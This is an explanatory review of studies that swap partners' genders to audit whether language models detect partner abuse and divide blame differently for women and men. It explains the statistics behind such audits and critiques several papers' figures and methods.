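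Two invented models are each tested on 475 stories, with an F/M and an M/F version of each story. Both models label 190 stories abusive when the victim is a woman and 171 when the victim is a man, so each has a detection rate of 40% for female victims and 36% for male victims.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive in both versions | 160 | 70 |
| Abusive only with a female victim | 30 | 120 |
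| Abusive only with a male victim | 11 | 101 |
| Abusive in neither version | 274 | 184 |
| Gap | 19 stories | 19 stories |
| McNemar's statistic | 361 ÷ 41 = 8.8 | 361 ÷ 221 = 1.6 |
| Probability of a gap this large by chance | about 0.3% | about 20% |

Model A rarely changes its answer when the people are swapped, and when it does, it usually recognises the abuse only in the version with a female victim. This is strong evidence that the swap affects its answers. Model B changes its answer on nearly half the stories, almost equally in both directions, so a gap of 19 could easily be due to chance. The two models would look identical in a report that gave only their detection rates.

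Model B may still be biased. Its results are compatible with a true gap between about 10 percentage points against male victims and 2 points in their favour. Averaging several answers to each version would narrow that range, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that paired comparisons with averaging can detect differences several times smaller. The reason Model B is so erratic is also worth investigating, since a victim of either sex might get a different answer by asking again.

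The version of the test matters when few answers change. Fagerland and colleagues describe a medical study in which eight of 21 children changed, seven of them in the same direction. The standard formula puts the probability of such a result at 3.4%, below the usual 5% threshold, while the traditional "exact" test puts it at 7.0%, above the threshold. Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise called the mid-*p* test, which gives 3.9%. An audit could face this choice with sexual abuse or choking if few of its stories include them.

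### Four couples in one equation

McNemar's test compares two versions at a time. To analyse all four together, both Prama and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues use logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds that the model will say "yes". For abuse, the equation is:

log-odds of "abusive" = β₀ + β₁(female victim) + β₂(female abuser) + β₃(female victim × female abuser) + *u*

Each bracket equals 1 if the description is true and 0 otherwise. The last term, *u*, varies by story because some stories look more abusive than others, whoever is in them. It also keeps the analysis from treating four versions of one post as unrelated posts.

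If all the brackets are 0, the couple is two men, so M/M is the reference group. The interaction term β₃ lets the effect of the abuser's sex depend on the victim's. The effect of a female abuser is therefore β₂ when the victim is a man and β₂ + β₃ when the victim is a woman.

The coefficients are easy to misread in a table of results, where researchers usually convert them to odds ratios, which multiply rather than add. Suppose the odds ratio for a female abuser is 0.6 and the interaction is 1.5. Replacing a male abuser with a female one then cuts the odds of detection by 40% if the victim is a man. If the victim is a woman, the odds ratio is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, a cut of only 10%. Concluding from the 0.6 that the model overlooks violence by women in general would be mostly wrong for lesbian couples. Dividing the female-abuser ratio by the female-victim ratio gives the odds of detection for F/M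 relative to M/F.

Odds ratios from this kind of model can also look alarmingly large. Sharma and colleagues report a ratio of 9.2, yet the share of writers blamed rises only from about 14% in one version to 23% in the other. The ratio applies to a single story, and most stories are so clear-cut that even multiplying the odds by nine would not change the verdict.

When an audit tests many coefficients, some will look significant by chance. Prama and colleagues report 120 coefficients (three for each of ten outcomes in four models), so about six should pass the 5% threshold even if gender made no difference. Sharma and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction that limits the expected share of chance findings among the results that pass.

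### Which version did the model get wrong?

Model A called 30 stories abusive only when the victim was a woman. It probably missed abuse of men in some of these stories and raised false alarms about men's behaviour towards women in others, but the table doesn't show how many of each. The developer's response should depend on the mix, because missed abuse calls for more sensitivity to male victims, while false alarms call for more caution about accusing men.

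Prama and colleagues acknowledge that they have no expert labels to compare the models' answers with, so they report how often a model answers "yes" rather than how often it is right. The lack of labels can also mislead because a model can treat all victims equally and still be wrong. A chatbot that never detected abuse, for example, would pass a swap audit. In Bolzoni and Capraro's test, two models gave the lowest possible rating every time and a third gave the highest every time, whoever the victim was.

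Reliable labels are hard to get. The forum votes that Sharma and colleagues used to select their posts offer a partial check, but the voters read only the original version and may have judged it by the same script that the audit is trying to detect. Specialists could do better, though the couple's sexes also influenced the police officers and crisis-centre staff in the last section. An audit could have specialists judge each story with the sexes removed, or show different versions to different specialists and see whether their labels shift.

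Researchers can detect errors this way even without labels for the correct answers. If the behaviour is the same in both versions, the right answer should be the same, so a model that gives two different answers must be wrong at least once. This reasoning fails only if the victim's sex is a legitimate reason to answer differently.

### The base-rate defence

A defender of the model could say that a gap between its answers for female and male victims is justified, because women suffer more partner abuse. Earlier research does support some difference here, whereas Schnepper and colleagues could call the gap they found a bias because no earlier research supported it.

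Suppose that 20% of women and 8% of men who write to a chatbot about their relationships are being abused, and that victims are ten times as likely as other people to send a certain message. Multiplying the starting odds by ten, as in the first section's formula, gives a 71% probability of abuse if the sender is a woman and 47% if the sender is a man. A model that labels a message as abuse whenever the probability exceeds 50% would therefore label the woman's message but not the man's, even though the messages are identical and the model made no reasoning error.

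The defence is coherent, but it relies heavily on the starting figures. In the official estimates for England and Wales, the rate for men is about two-thirds of the rate for women. If the woman's figure stays at 20% and the man's is two-thirds of that, his probability after the message is about 60%, and both get the same answer. The calculation requires the rate among people who ask a chatbot for help, which none of these surveys measures.

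An audit can also test this defence. Strong evidence should nearly close the gap, as it did in the first section's example of the phone and the door, so a model that still detected abuse more readily when the victim was female, even in stories full of threats and choking, would not be following base rates. A model that did follow them should also detect abuse more readily when the victim is gay or bisexual, because surveys find higher rates in these groups, so a model that does this for women but not for gay men is using statistics selectively.

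The defence based on base rates doesn't fit every question. Prama and colleagues ask whether the post *describes* partner violence. If the writer says their partner punched them, it does, however common or rare surveys find such violence to be. Base rates are more relevant when the model has to infer a pattern from one or two incidents, as it must with coercive control.

Whether a chatbot should let gender set its starting point depends partly on what it is about to do. If missing real abuse is nine times as harmful as raising the subject needlessly, the chatbot should raise it whenever the probability of abuse is above 10%. Both 71% and 47% are far above that, so the man and the woman should both get a sentence that calls the behaviour controlling and mentions a helpline, even if every number in the defender's argument is right.

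The case for using gender is strongest when the message contains almost no evidence. If the chance of abuse is 20% for women and 8% for men, a chatbot with a 10% threshold would mention abuse only to women. Defenders of this approach can argue that people learn to ignore warnings, and that a user may resent the suggestion that a decent partner is dangerous. Giving warnings where they are most likely to help reduces the number of pointless ones.

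But followed literally, this policy would have the chatbot bring up abuse with every woman who asked about her relationship, and with no man until he volunteered something worse. The victims it missed would all be men, and male victims have often had trouble getting anyone to take them seriously. The calculation also ignores the chatbot's ability to ask questions. Asking "What happens if you say no?" takes a few seconds, and the answer may well be better evidence than the user's sex. More drastic responses, such as telling someone to leave, require a higher probability of abuse, and the chatbot should also reach that by learning more about the couple. On balance, gender is a poor reason to withhold information that is easy to give, though it remains a fair reason not to treat every gap in an audit as proof of faulty reasoning.

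### How far the wording can move the result

Even a careful audit measures a model's behaviour with one particular prompt. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested how much an irrelevant sentence could change a measure of gender bias. They gave five fairly small open models 360 sentences with a missing pronoun. In one, a mechanic tells a customer that "he" or "she" has finished a repair, and nothing reveals the mechanic's sex. The researchers then added a sentence in front that used "his" or "her" for the customer, which still revealed nothing about the mechanic.

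Without the extra sentence, four of the five models' choices followed common stereotypes about who does which job. With it, that pattern weakened or disappeared in most cases. In most models, the best predictor of the mechanic's pronoun became the customer's pronoun, which the models often just repeated. In 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, neither repetition nor any other uniform shift could explain the change, so no single adjustment could have corrected for it. The order of the two options also mattered. In one model, such changes appeared in more than a quarter of pairs when "he" came first but in only 3% when "she" did.

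Choosing a pronoun is much simpler than judging a relationship, and larger models may be more reliable. Kumar and colleagues also didn't test people, who might be distracted in similar ways. Still, forum posts often mention mothers, sisters and ex-boyfriends, whose pronouns stay the same when the couple's change. If a model mixes these people up with the couple, part of a measured gap could come from that confusion.

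The practical remedy is to ask about each story in several ways, changing the order of the answers and the instructions, and to check whether the gap remains. Different wordings of one story can't be counted as separate stories when estimating uncertainty, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases. It cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the error were 60%, Model A's statistic of 8.8 would fall to about 1.4.

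## How often models detect abuse when the partners' genders are swapped

Prama and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether models overlook male victims. They gave four versions of 475 Reddit posts to Grok 3, Gemini 3, Llama 4 and a model from OpenAI. According to their abstract, the detection rate falls "systematically" when the victim is a man and the abuser a woman. All four models detected abuse less often in these cases than when a man abused a man, but only two showed a noticeable gap compared with cases where a man abused a woman.

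| Model | F/M | M/F | M/M | F/F | F/M minus M/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 16.2% | 12.2% | 17.1% | 14.8% | 4.0 points |
| Grok 3 | 19.7% | 16.4% | 19.9% | 16.1% | 3.4 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.3% | 31.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% | 0.8 points |
| Llama 4 | 31.1% | 30.6% | 36.3% | 40.1% | 0.5 points |

The last column compares a woman abused by a man with a man abused by a woman. The OpenAI model's gap of 4.0 points amounts to about 19 posts. Because the model rarely detected abuse at all, this means it detected about a quarter less when the victim was the man. Grok's gap is about 16 posts, Gemini's is 4 and Llama's is 2.

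The differences between models are much larger than the differences from swapping genders. Llama answered "yes" to 30.6% of the M/F stories and the OpenAI model to 12.2% of the same stories, so for a man describing an abusive girlfriend, the choice of chatbot would matter far more than his gender. Without expert labels, we can't tell which model is more accurate.

### Male victims and female abusers

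The largest fall in abuse detection that Prama and colleagues report is Llama's, from 40.1% for women abused by women to 30.6% for men abused by women, or about 9.5 points. This comparison changes the victim from a woman to a man, but it also changes the couple from lesbian to straight. Llama's rate for women abused by men was 31.1%, so nearly all of the fall appears even when the victim stays a woman, and it would be a mistake to attribute the 9.5 points to the victim being male.

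Stories about men abused by men are the best evidence that having a male victim doesn't by itself lower detection. The OpenAI model and Grok detected abuse more often in these stories than in any others, and Gemini's detection rate for them tied for its highest. Only Llama detected abuse clearly more often in stories about another pairing, two women.

Grok's detection rate seems to depend almost entirely on the abuser's sex. Making the abuser a woman lowered the rate by 3.6 points whether the victim was a man or a woman. Changing the victim's sex moved it by only 0.2 points, or one post. The OpenAI model also detected abuse less often when the abuser was a woman, by 4.9 points for male victims and 1.5 points for female victims. Sharma and colleagues found the reverse for blame, where the sex of the person on the receiving end mattered more.

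Gemini and Llama, by contrast, detected abuse more often in the two same-sex versions than in the two straight ones, and hardly distinguished between the straight versions. The higher rates of abuse that gay, lesbian and bisexual people report in surveys don't explain this well, because a model that followed surveys should also have shown a clearer gap between F/M and M/F. The models may instead have picked up a stereotype that same-sex relationships are troubled. In that case, the higher detection rate would mean more false alarms about same-sex couples rather than better protection for them.

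### What the odds ratios add

Prama and colleagues also fitted the regression described in the last section, with two men as the reference couple.

| Model | Female abuser, male victim | Female victim, male abuser | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 0.504 | 0.906 | 1.885 |
| Grok 3 | 0.752 | 1.000 | 1.017 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.827 | 0.860 | 1.405 |
| Llama 4 | 0.774 | 0.789 | 1.923 |

The strongest result in the study is that every model answered "yes" less often for men abused by women than for men abused by men. All four ratios, shown in the first column, are statistically significant. That column covers only male victims, so Prama and colleagues' description of a female abuser as a "consistent negative predictor" of detection is too broad. When the victim is a woman, replacing a male abuser with a female one multiplies the odds of detection by 0.76 in Grok and 0.95 in the OpenAI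 model, but by 1.16 in Gemini and 1.49 in Llama. Gemini and Llama are therefore more likely to recognise the abuse of a woman when the abuser is also a woman.

Based on the same ratios, the OpenAI model's odds of detecting abuse were 1.80 times as high when a man abused a woman as when a woman abused a man. The corresponding figure was 1.33 for Grok, 1.04 for Gemini and 1.02 for Llama. The paper does not report a significance test for this comparison.

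The OpenAI model's published odds ratio of 0.504 indicates a larger drop than its percentages do. A fall from 17.1% to 12.2% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.68. For most of the questions that allowed only "yes" or "no", the published ratios agree closely with the percentages. The questions about abuse and intent also allowed "unclear", and there the two disagree for the OpenAI model and, less severely, for Grok. Perhaps the regression left out the "unclear" answers, which the percentages count as failures to detect abuse. If so, making the abuser a woman not only reduced the OpenAI model's "yes" answers but also changed some "unclear" answers to "no", so some users who would have been asked for more detail would instead be told that nothing is wrong.

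### Seeing abuse without seeing control

The questionnaire also had a question on whether the abuser apparently intended to exert power and control. This question is closer to coercive control than the one about violence, and it produced the widest gap between women and men in straight couples.

| Model | F/M | M/F | M/M | F/F | F/M minus M/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 20.3% | 15.4% | 21.3% | 17.1% | 4.9 points |
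| Grok 3 | 20.6% | 16.8% | 20.3% | 16.8% | 3.8 points |
| Gemini 3 | 31.2% | 30.7% | 32.8% | 32.8% | 0.6 points |
| Llama 4 | 31.9% | 21.7% | 28.9% | 39.9% | 10.2 points |

Llama detected abuse at nearly the same rate in both sets of stories about straight couples, but it detected an intent to control in about 151 of the F/M stories and 103 of the M/F stories. So a man whose girlfriend controls him might get an answer from Llama that calls her behaviour abusive but attributes it to temper or insecurity. That could change the advice he gets, because a partner who loses her temper poses different risks from one who is deliberately isolating him. An audit that tested only whether Llama detected abuse would have found almost no gender bias in its answers about straight couples.

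Here, too, the paper emphasises a larger number: with female abusers, Llama detected intent 18.1 points less often when the victim was a man rather than a woman. Much of this fall relates to the victim's sex, unlike the fall in abuse detection. Llama also detected intent less often for male victims when the abuser was a man, by 3.0 points.

The odds ratios for a female abuser with a male victim were 0.371 for the OpenAI model, 0.683 for Llama, 0.730 for Grok and 0.899 for Gemini, and all but Gemini's were significant. The OpenAI ratio again looks far lower than the ratio of about 0.67 implied by the percentages. When the abuser was a man, the victim's gender had no significant effect in any of the four models. The interaction between the abuser's and victim's genders was significant only in Llama, at 2.076.

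### Which kinds of abuse the test covers

The gap for emotional abuse resembles the gap for abuse in general. The OpenAI model reported emotional abuse in 30.6% of F/M stories and 26.4% of M/F stories, and Grok reported it in 30.2% and 26.6%. For Gemini and Llama, the difference was about one percentage point. When the victim was male, all four models had significantly lower odds of answering "yes" for both emotional and psychological abuse if the abuser was female.

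Physical abuse shows no such pattern. The OpenAI model and Grok reported it slightly more often when a woman abused a man, Llama reported it less often, and Gemini reported it equally often either way. But the models found physical abuse in only 2% to 6% of the posts, or 9 to 28 per version, which is too few to show whether they treat a wife's violence as less serious, as the Swedish and American readers did.

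The paper's most startling figure, an interaction of 9.316 for Llama on technology-facilitated abuse (such as tracking a partner's phone), also comes from small numbers. Prama and colleagues interpret this and a similar result for emotional abuse as a "compensatory increase" in recognition for couples of two women. Llama reported technology-facilitated abuse in about 26 stories with two women and 24 with two men, compared with 9 and 8 in the straight versions. The ratio is large because both straight versions scored low, and Llama treated the two same-sex couples almost alike. The paper's tables also misleadingly call this category "coercive control", although the question put to the models mentioned only unhealthy behaviour involving technology.

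The models also had to judge whether either partner showed the effects typical of a victim of abuse, but the results for this question are unpublished. They would be especially useful because much of the long dispute about women's and men's violence is about its effects. They could show whether a model treats the same sleepless nights as a sign of abuse in a woman and as ordinary stress in a man.

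### How far to trust the figures

Prama and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 1.0 and report no repeated runs, so some of the gaps could be noise. Sharma and colleagues collected repeated verdicts, which give a rough idea of how much answers vary between runs, though their task and most of their models were different.

If one answer in twenty departs from a model's usual verdict, about the middle of the reported range, two runs on identical stories would disagree on about 45 of 475 posts. Most of these disagreements would cancel out, and the net gap would exceed 13 posts only about 5% of the time. If one answer in ten departs, that threshold rises to about 18 posts. The OpenAI model's gap of 19 between the straight couples passes both thresholds, and Grok's gap of 16 passes only the lower one. Gemini's gap of 4 and Llama's gap of 2 are well within the range expected from chance.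 The gap between men abused by men and men abused by women is more reliable, at 17 to 27 posts in every model.

Gemini's results contain a more serious problem. Its rates for two women and two men are identical to two decimal places on all ten outcomes, from cheating to financial abuse. Probably one set of answers was used twice. Coincidence is not a believable explanation, since the other three models never come close to this. A copying mistake in one table wouldn't explain it either, because Gemini's odds ratios also imply the same odds for both couples on every outcome. If so, at least one of Gemini's same-sex rates is wrong, and its 35.5% for men abused by men can't be relied on. The comparison between Gemini's two straight versions doesn't depend on the duplicated row.

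It is also unclear which OpenAI model Prama and colleagues tested. It is "GPT-5o" in the abstract and "GPT-4o" in the table of odds ratios, while the reference is to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5. This matters because the model has the largest gap in abuse detection between the straight couples. The researchers' web page for the paper also uses "GPT-5o" and links to their code, but lists no corrected version. A smaller problem is that the percentages match totals of between 473 and 477 posts per version, though each version should have 475.

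The lack of expert labels limits the conclusions more than any of these slips does. Prama and colleagues plan to compare the models with experts and to try other temperatures. The audit is decent evidence that two models treated the straight couples differently, but it doesn't show how many abused men those models would miss.

### Other measurements of detection

Studies with better labels have not varied the victim's gender. *Exploring the efficacy of ChatGPT in understanding and identifying intimate partner violence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, on 500 posts about partner violence and 80 about non-violent family tension, all from forums where people seek help. Judged against human experts, ChatGPT identified 91.2% of the cases of violence. Its mistakes mostly involved content policies or subtle context.

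The 91.2% rate is far better than any in Prama and colleagues' table, but it comes from different posts. People on a forum about partner violence have often recognised the abuse already, whereas someone asking for general relationship advice may not have. The rate also pools all the victims. If it applies to the 500 violent posts, ChatGPT missed about 44 of them, but the rate doesn't show whether those victims were mostly men or mostly women. Swapping the partners' genders in these expert-labelled posts would test whether gender affects detection.

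In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 36 women and 14 men who had lived through partner violence, and turned each person's answers into a short case description. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet identified partner violence in all 50. GPT-4's rating of the danger matched the person's own in 88% of cases, and Claude's matched in 86%.

If the stories kept the sex of the people they were based on, these older models recognised all 14 male victims. This is weak evidence that they recognise male victims when the abuse is spelled out, since a model that missed nearly one such man in five would still have a 5% chance of getting all 14 right. The stories were also easy to judge. In the example that Vowels and colleagues print, a woman's partner isolates her, shoves her, takes her earnings and coerces her into sex. GPT-4 had helped to edit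 the stories it later judged. None of the stories described a relationship without abuse, so the test could not measure false alarms. There were only six or seven disagreements about danger per model, and the results are not reported separately for women and men.

Asking a model whether a story contains abuse may also make detection look easier than it is in conversation. Chang and colleagues recorded whether models called a boyfriend's phone tracking controlling when the user had asked only for help with an apology. In English, five of the seven models did so in 54% to 64% of replies, depending on the boyfriend's excuse. The abuser was always a boyfriend, so these results can't be compared by gender. Bolzoni and Capraro varied the victim's sex when testing newer models, but they measured how acceptable the models judged abuse to be, not whether they noticed it.

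Vowels and colleagues later used more realistic conversations, in which research assistants played ten victims of partner violence talking to Amanda, a relationship-support chatbot built on GPT-4o. A second model monitored for signs of danger and passed the conversation to a third, which worked through a list of safety questions. The system asked 95% of the required questions about partner violence. It skipped some in one case, after the user reported feeling unsafe and being "scared to do anything she may not like". The chatbot expressed sympathy and asked what might help the user feel safer, but did not finish checking how dangerous the partner was.

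The abuser in that conversation was a woman. Vowels and colleagues attribute the lapse to the chatbot's attempt to deal with the immediate fear, and a single case is no reason to prefer a gendered explanation. Running the same chat several times with "she" changed to "he" would be an easy way to test whether gender played a part.

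## How models divide blame and sympathy between women and men

Two replies can both recognise abuse but differ in how much they blame the person responsible. If a woman mentions that she reads her boyfriend's messages, a chatbot might tell her to stop violating his privacy, or it might ask what makes her feel so insecure. A detection rate could count these replies as equal because both recognise a problem. Several teams have directly compared models' blame and sympathy, and most found that models judge men more harshly than women for the same bad behaviour.

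### Confessions from the person at fault

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, gave ten models 1,298 stories told by the person who behaved badly. Their test, GAMA-Bench, covers couples, coworkers and strangers. In the stories about couples, the narrator controls a partner's money, invades their privacy, emotionally blackmails them, uses minor violence or interferes with their career. The misconduct ranges from mild friction to extreme coercion.

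Language models wrote the GAMA-Bench stories without giving anyone a gender. Other models rejected stories that contained gender clues or seemed unrealistic, and human experts screened the rest. A program then made two copies of each story about a couple, adding "I am a man" and "my girlfriend" to one and "I am a woman" and "my boyfriend" to the other. The stories avoid details such as pregnancy and height, which make it hard to swap the genders in real posts. But some are odd, such as one in which a couple train for bird-mimicry competitions and the narrator secretly listens to the partner's practice recordings. Few people would call that abuse, so GAMA-Bench tests how models treat bad behaviour in general, with some partner abuse among the most severe cases.

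The stories about couples end with questions about whether the narrator's reaction was reasonable and what the partner should do. Gemini 3 Pro scored each reply on six measures. It counted punitive words such as "toxic" and therapeutic ones such as "insecure", and rated from 1 to 5 how serious the reply made the situation sound. It also estimated how much of the reply expressed sympathy for the narrator and how much corrected them, and judged whether the reply put all the blame on them.

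On average, replies to men contained 3.3 more punitive words than replies to women, rated 0.40 points higher for seriousness, and had a 14 percentage point larger share of correction. Replies to women contained 1.3 more therapeutic words and had a 9 percentage point larger share of sympathy. The gap in blame was 23 points.

| Model | Man fully blamed | Woman fully blamed | Gap | Gap when GPT-5.4 scored the replies |
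|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 76.7% | 39.3% | 37.4 points | 40.7 points |
| Qwen3 | 71.1% | 38.7% | 32.5 points | 30.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.2% | 62.6% | 25.6 points | 25.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2% | 61.0% | 24.3 points | 30.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 22.3 points | 21.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% | 66.6% | 22.3 points | 36.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.9% | 66.9% | 21.0 points | 37.0 points |
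| MiniMax-M2.7 | 55.7% | 36.7% | 19.0 points | 17.7 points |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.2% | 70.2% | 18.0 points | 23.6 points |
| Kimi-2.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% | 7.5 points | 10.2 points |

These figures also indicate how often the models blamed victims, because if a reply didn't put all the blame on the narrator, the scorer could choose only "both equally" or "victim mostly". GPT-5.4 therefore put at least half the blame on the wronged partner in about 32% of the stories where that partner was a man, and in about 10% where the partner was a woman.

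The gap narrowed as the misconduct grew worse, much as it did when Swedish students judged a beating instead of two slaps, but it remained even at the most severe level. It also depended on the kind of misconduct, with the difference in full blame averaging 26 points for invasions of privacy and 19 for minor violence. Perhaps a shove is harder to explain sympathetically than reading someone's messages. If so, a woman is most likely to be excused for the nonviolent tactics of coercive control.

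Survey figures can't justify the gap in blame, because the narrators admit what they did and the model doesn't have to guess. The figures might justify part of the gap in seriousness, since men's violence injures more people. It's harder to say which replies are wrong. For the bird-mimicry couple, suggesting that both partners talk may be fairer than a lecture, so the man may be getting too much blame. When the coercion is extreme, sharing the blame with the victim is much harder to defend.

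### Can the scores be trusted?

Gemini had the original story and the identities of the aggressor and the victim when it scored each reply. It could therefore have applied the gendered script itself, for example by counting "unacceptable" as punitive towards a man but overlooking it in a reply to a woman. Si and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4, and the gap had the same direction in 117 of 120 comparisons. The sizes agreed less well, with the average gap in full blame rising from 23 points to 27 and Gemini 3 Pro's gap rising from 22 to 36. GPT-5.4 also had the identities, so the two scorers could share a bias.

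A comparison with human readers gives more reason to trust Gemini's judgments. Three volunteers with backgrounds in sociology compared 200 pairs of replies, each pair written by the same model about the same story. They did not see the story, the narrator's gender or the model's name, although a reply that mentions "your girlfriend" can reveal the gender. For each pair, they chose the more punitive reply or called it a tie, and did the same for three other measures. Their majority choice matched Gemini's in 76% to 83% of pairs, depending on the measure. So readers can notice the difference in tone, but this doesn't confirm that the gap in blame is exactly 23 points.

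The difference can be large in a single case. In one published example, a story about strangers, a lorry driver on a cliff road pretends to shake with fear so that another driver will reverse out of the way. When the lorry driver was a woman, Kimi praised her for "a masterclass in de-escalation under pressure", but when the driver was a man, it told him that "the manipulation is a problem". The researchers picked this example as an illustration, and most pairs of replies are surely more alike.

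### The wrongdoer's gender or the victim's

GAMA-Bench has no same-sex couples, so whenever one partner's gender changes in its stories about couples, the other's changes too. Comparing these stories therefore can't show whether models are harsher on men who do wrong, more protective of women who are wronged, or both.

In the stories about coworkers and strangers, only the narrator has a stated gender. The gap in full blame averages 6 points in these stories and is under 3 for GPT-5.4, which suggests that the narrator's gender has a fairly small effect by itself. However, an argument with a stranger differs from a relationship in many ways, and models sometimes assume the other person's gender. In one story, the narrator accuses someone in a park of secretly filming people. The story never states that person's gender, but ByteDance's model Doubao wrote "he" when the narrator was a woman and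 "they" when the narrator was a man.

Sharma and colleagues separated the two effects in their forum quarrels by changing each person's gender independently. When the writer became a woman, the odds that a model blamed the writer fell by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. When the other person became a woman, the odds of blaming the writer rose to between 2.7 and 9.2 times what they had been. GAMA-Bench's swap makes both changes at once. The coefficients from the regression, which is on a logarithmic scale, show how much of the combined effect comes from the other person:

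share from the other person = other person's coefficient ÷ (other person's coefficient + size of writer's coefficient)

For GPT-5 mini, this share is 2.22 ÷ (2.22 + 0.43), or 84%. For the other three models, it ranges from 74% to 92%. If the same split holds for GAMA-Bench, most of its gap reflects protectiveness towards wronged women, and "harsher on male" describes only the smaller part. But the split may well differ there, because the quarrels are milder and the models are different.

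In one quarrel, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts that the degree will justify the extra rent and debt. All four models accept his reasons when the partner is his boyfriend, but three blame him when the partner is his girlfriend. GPT-5 mini then treats his refusal as pressure on her career rather than a sensible worry about money. Because this swap also turns a gay couple into a straight one, it doesn't isolate the effect of the partner's gender. In posts unrelated to romance, making the other person a woman still raised the odds of blame, but only by a factor of 2.1 to 4.2.

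Sharma and colleagues also had the models rate the other person from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sympathy and responsibility. The same person scored 0.42 to 0.50 points higher for sympathy and 0.34 to 0.55 points lower for responsibility when described as a woman. In most of the models, verdicts changed more often when sympathy rose more. This doesn't prove that sympathy caused the changes, because a model could reach a verdict for some other reason and rate the people to match.

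A chatbot that behaved as these four models did would be more likely to find fault with a man who wrote to it about abuse by his girlfriend than with a woman who described the same abuse by her boyfriend.

### Arguments between spouses

Models favoured women in such disputes well before 2026. Levy and colleagues made thirteen models choose which of two spouses was right, and all thirteen sided with women more often than men, with gender-neutral names in between. Their bias scores become easier to read as the share of disputes that the woman wins. A choice of the first-named spouse counts as −1 and a choice of the second as +1. The bias score is the average when the woman comes second minus the average when she comes first, which works out as:

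share won by the woman = (bias score + 2) ÷ 4

The score of 0.386 for GPT-4o means that the woman won about 60% of the time. She won 82% of the time with text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, and 55% with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

Levy and colleagues took the topics from a World Health Organization questionnaire on domestic violence, but most of the disputes are about things like schools and dinner guests. A few come closer to abuse, as when one spouse comes home drunk and wants sex and the other doesn't. In 16 of the 29 disputes, one spouse plays the traditional husband's role, for example by insisting that the other stay at home with the children. Models tended to side with the other spouse in these disputes, even when that spouse had a man's name, and in most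 models the gender gap was smaller than in the remaining disputes. The models therefore responded to behaviour as well as gender, and gender seems to have counted for more when neither spouse was obviously imposing on the other.

This result strengthens the GAMA-Bench finding because the method is so different. Other audits have found that names and labels can give different results, yet both of these tests favour women. One weakness, which GAMA-Bench avoids, is that the models had to pick one spouse, and the researchers reworded some prompts until they did. Forcing a choice can turn a slight preference into a large gap, whereas real chatbots can say that both spouses have a point.

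At least one newer test found a much smaller effect. According to *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026), models tested in a November 2026 conference paper assigned men 0.16 points more fault than women on a scale from 0 to 7. The effect varied with the model and the kind of rule the person had broken. A user would hardly notice a difference that small in a single answer.

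### A nuclear apocalypse

In Bolzoni and Capraro's test, six of the ten models rated abusing a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse as more acceptable than abusing a woman for the same purpose. Mistral Small 4 showed a clear gap only for torture, the other act in the test, and the remaining three models showed no gap for either act. The table gives the six models' average ratings on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree that the act is acceptable) to 7 (strongly agree).

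| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully accepted torturing a woman but almost entirely rejected abusing her. Torture is normally worse than abuse, so weighing harm would not produce this result. More likely, the phrase "abuse a woman" triggers a learned refusal that "torture a woman" does not. PsyPost's *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases* describes an earlier study of GPT models that supports this explanation. When asked directly to rank such acts, GPT-4 put torture above abuse and said that gender made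 no difference, so asking a model about its bias appears to be a poor way to detect it.

The dilemma differs from a person describing their relationship because it has no couple, no history and no user in danger, and it already uses the word "abuse", which a real user may never do. The model has to judge whether an enormous benefit would justify a future act, while a chatbot has to recognise something that has already happened and brought no such benefit. A model could accept abusing a man to save the world and still correctly tell a man that his wife is abusing him. The model also has to answer with a single number, so it can't qualify its answer as a chatbot might.

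The dilemma adds further evidence that the victim's gender matters when no wrongdoer's gender is given. Bolzoni and Capraro compare this with experiments in which people were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman. The gap for abuse also differed widely between models. It was 5.06 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.27 for Claude Fable 5, so one developer's chatbot may not share another's bias.

### Advice on sentencing

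*The effect of prompt framing on AI-generated sentencing recommendations* (2026) tested what sentences Copilot, Gemini, GPT, Grok, Mistral and Perplexity would recommend for an aggravated assault in a domestic violence case. The two versions of the case differed only in whether the offender was male or female. The models consistently recommended lower sentences for the woman and rated her as less of a threat to the community.

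A threat rating is a prediction, so rating men as more threatening could be defended on the grounds that men's violence does more harm on average. Different criminal sentences for the same act are harder to justify on those grounds, at least for anyone who thinks punishment should depend on what the offender did. If both versions involved a straight couple, the victim's sex changed along with the offender's, which leaves the same ambiguity as in GAMA-Bench.

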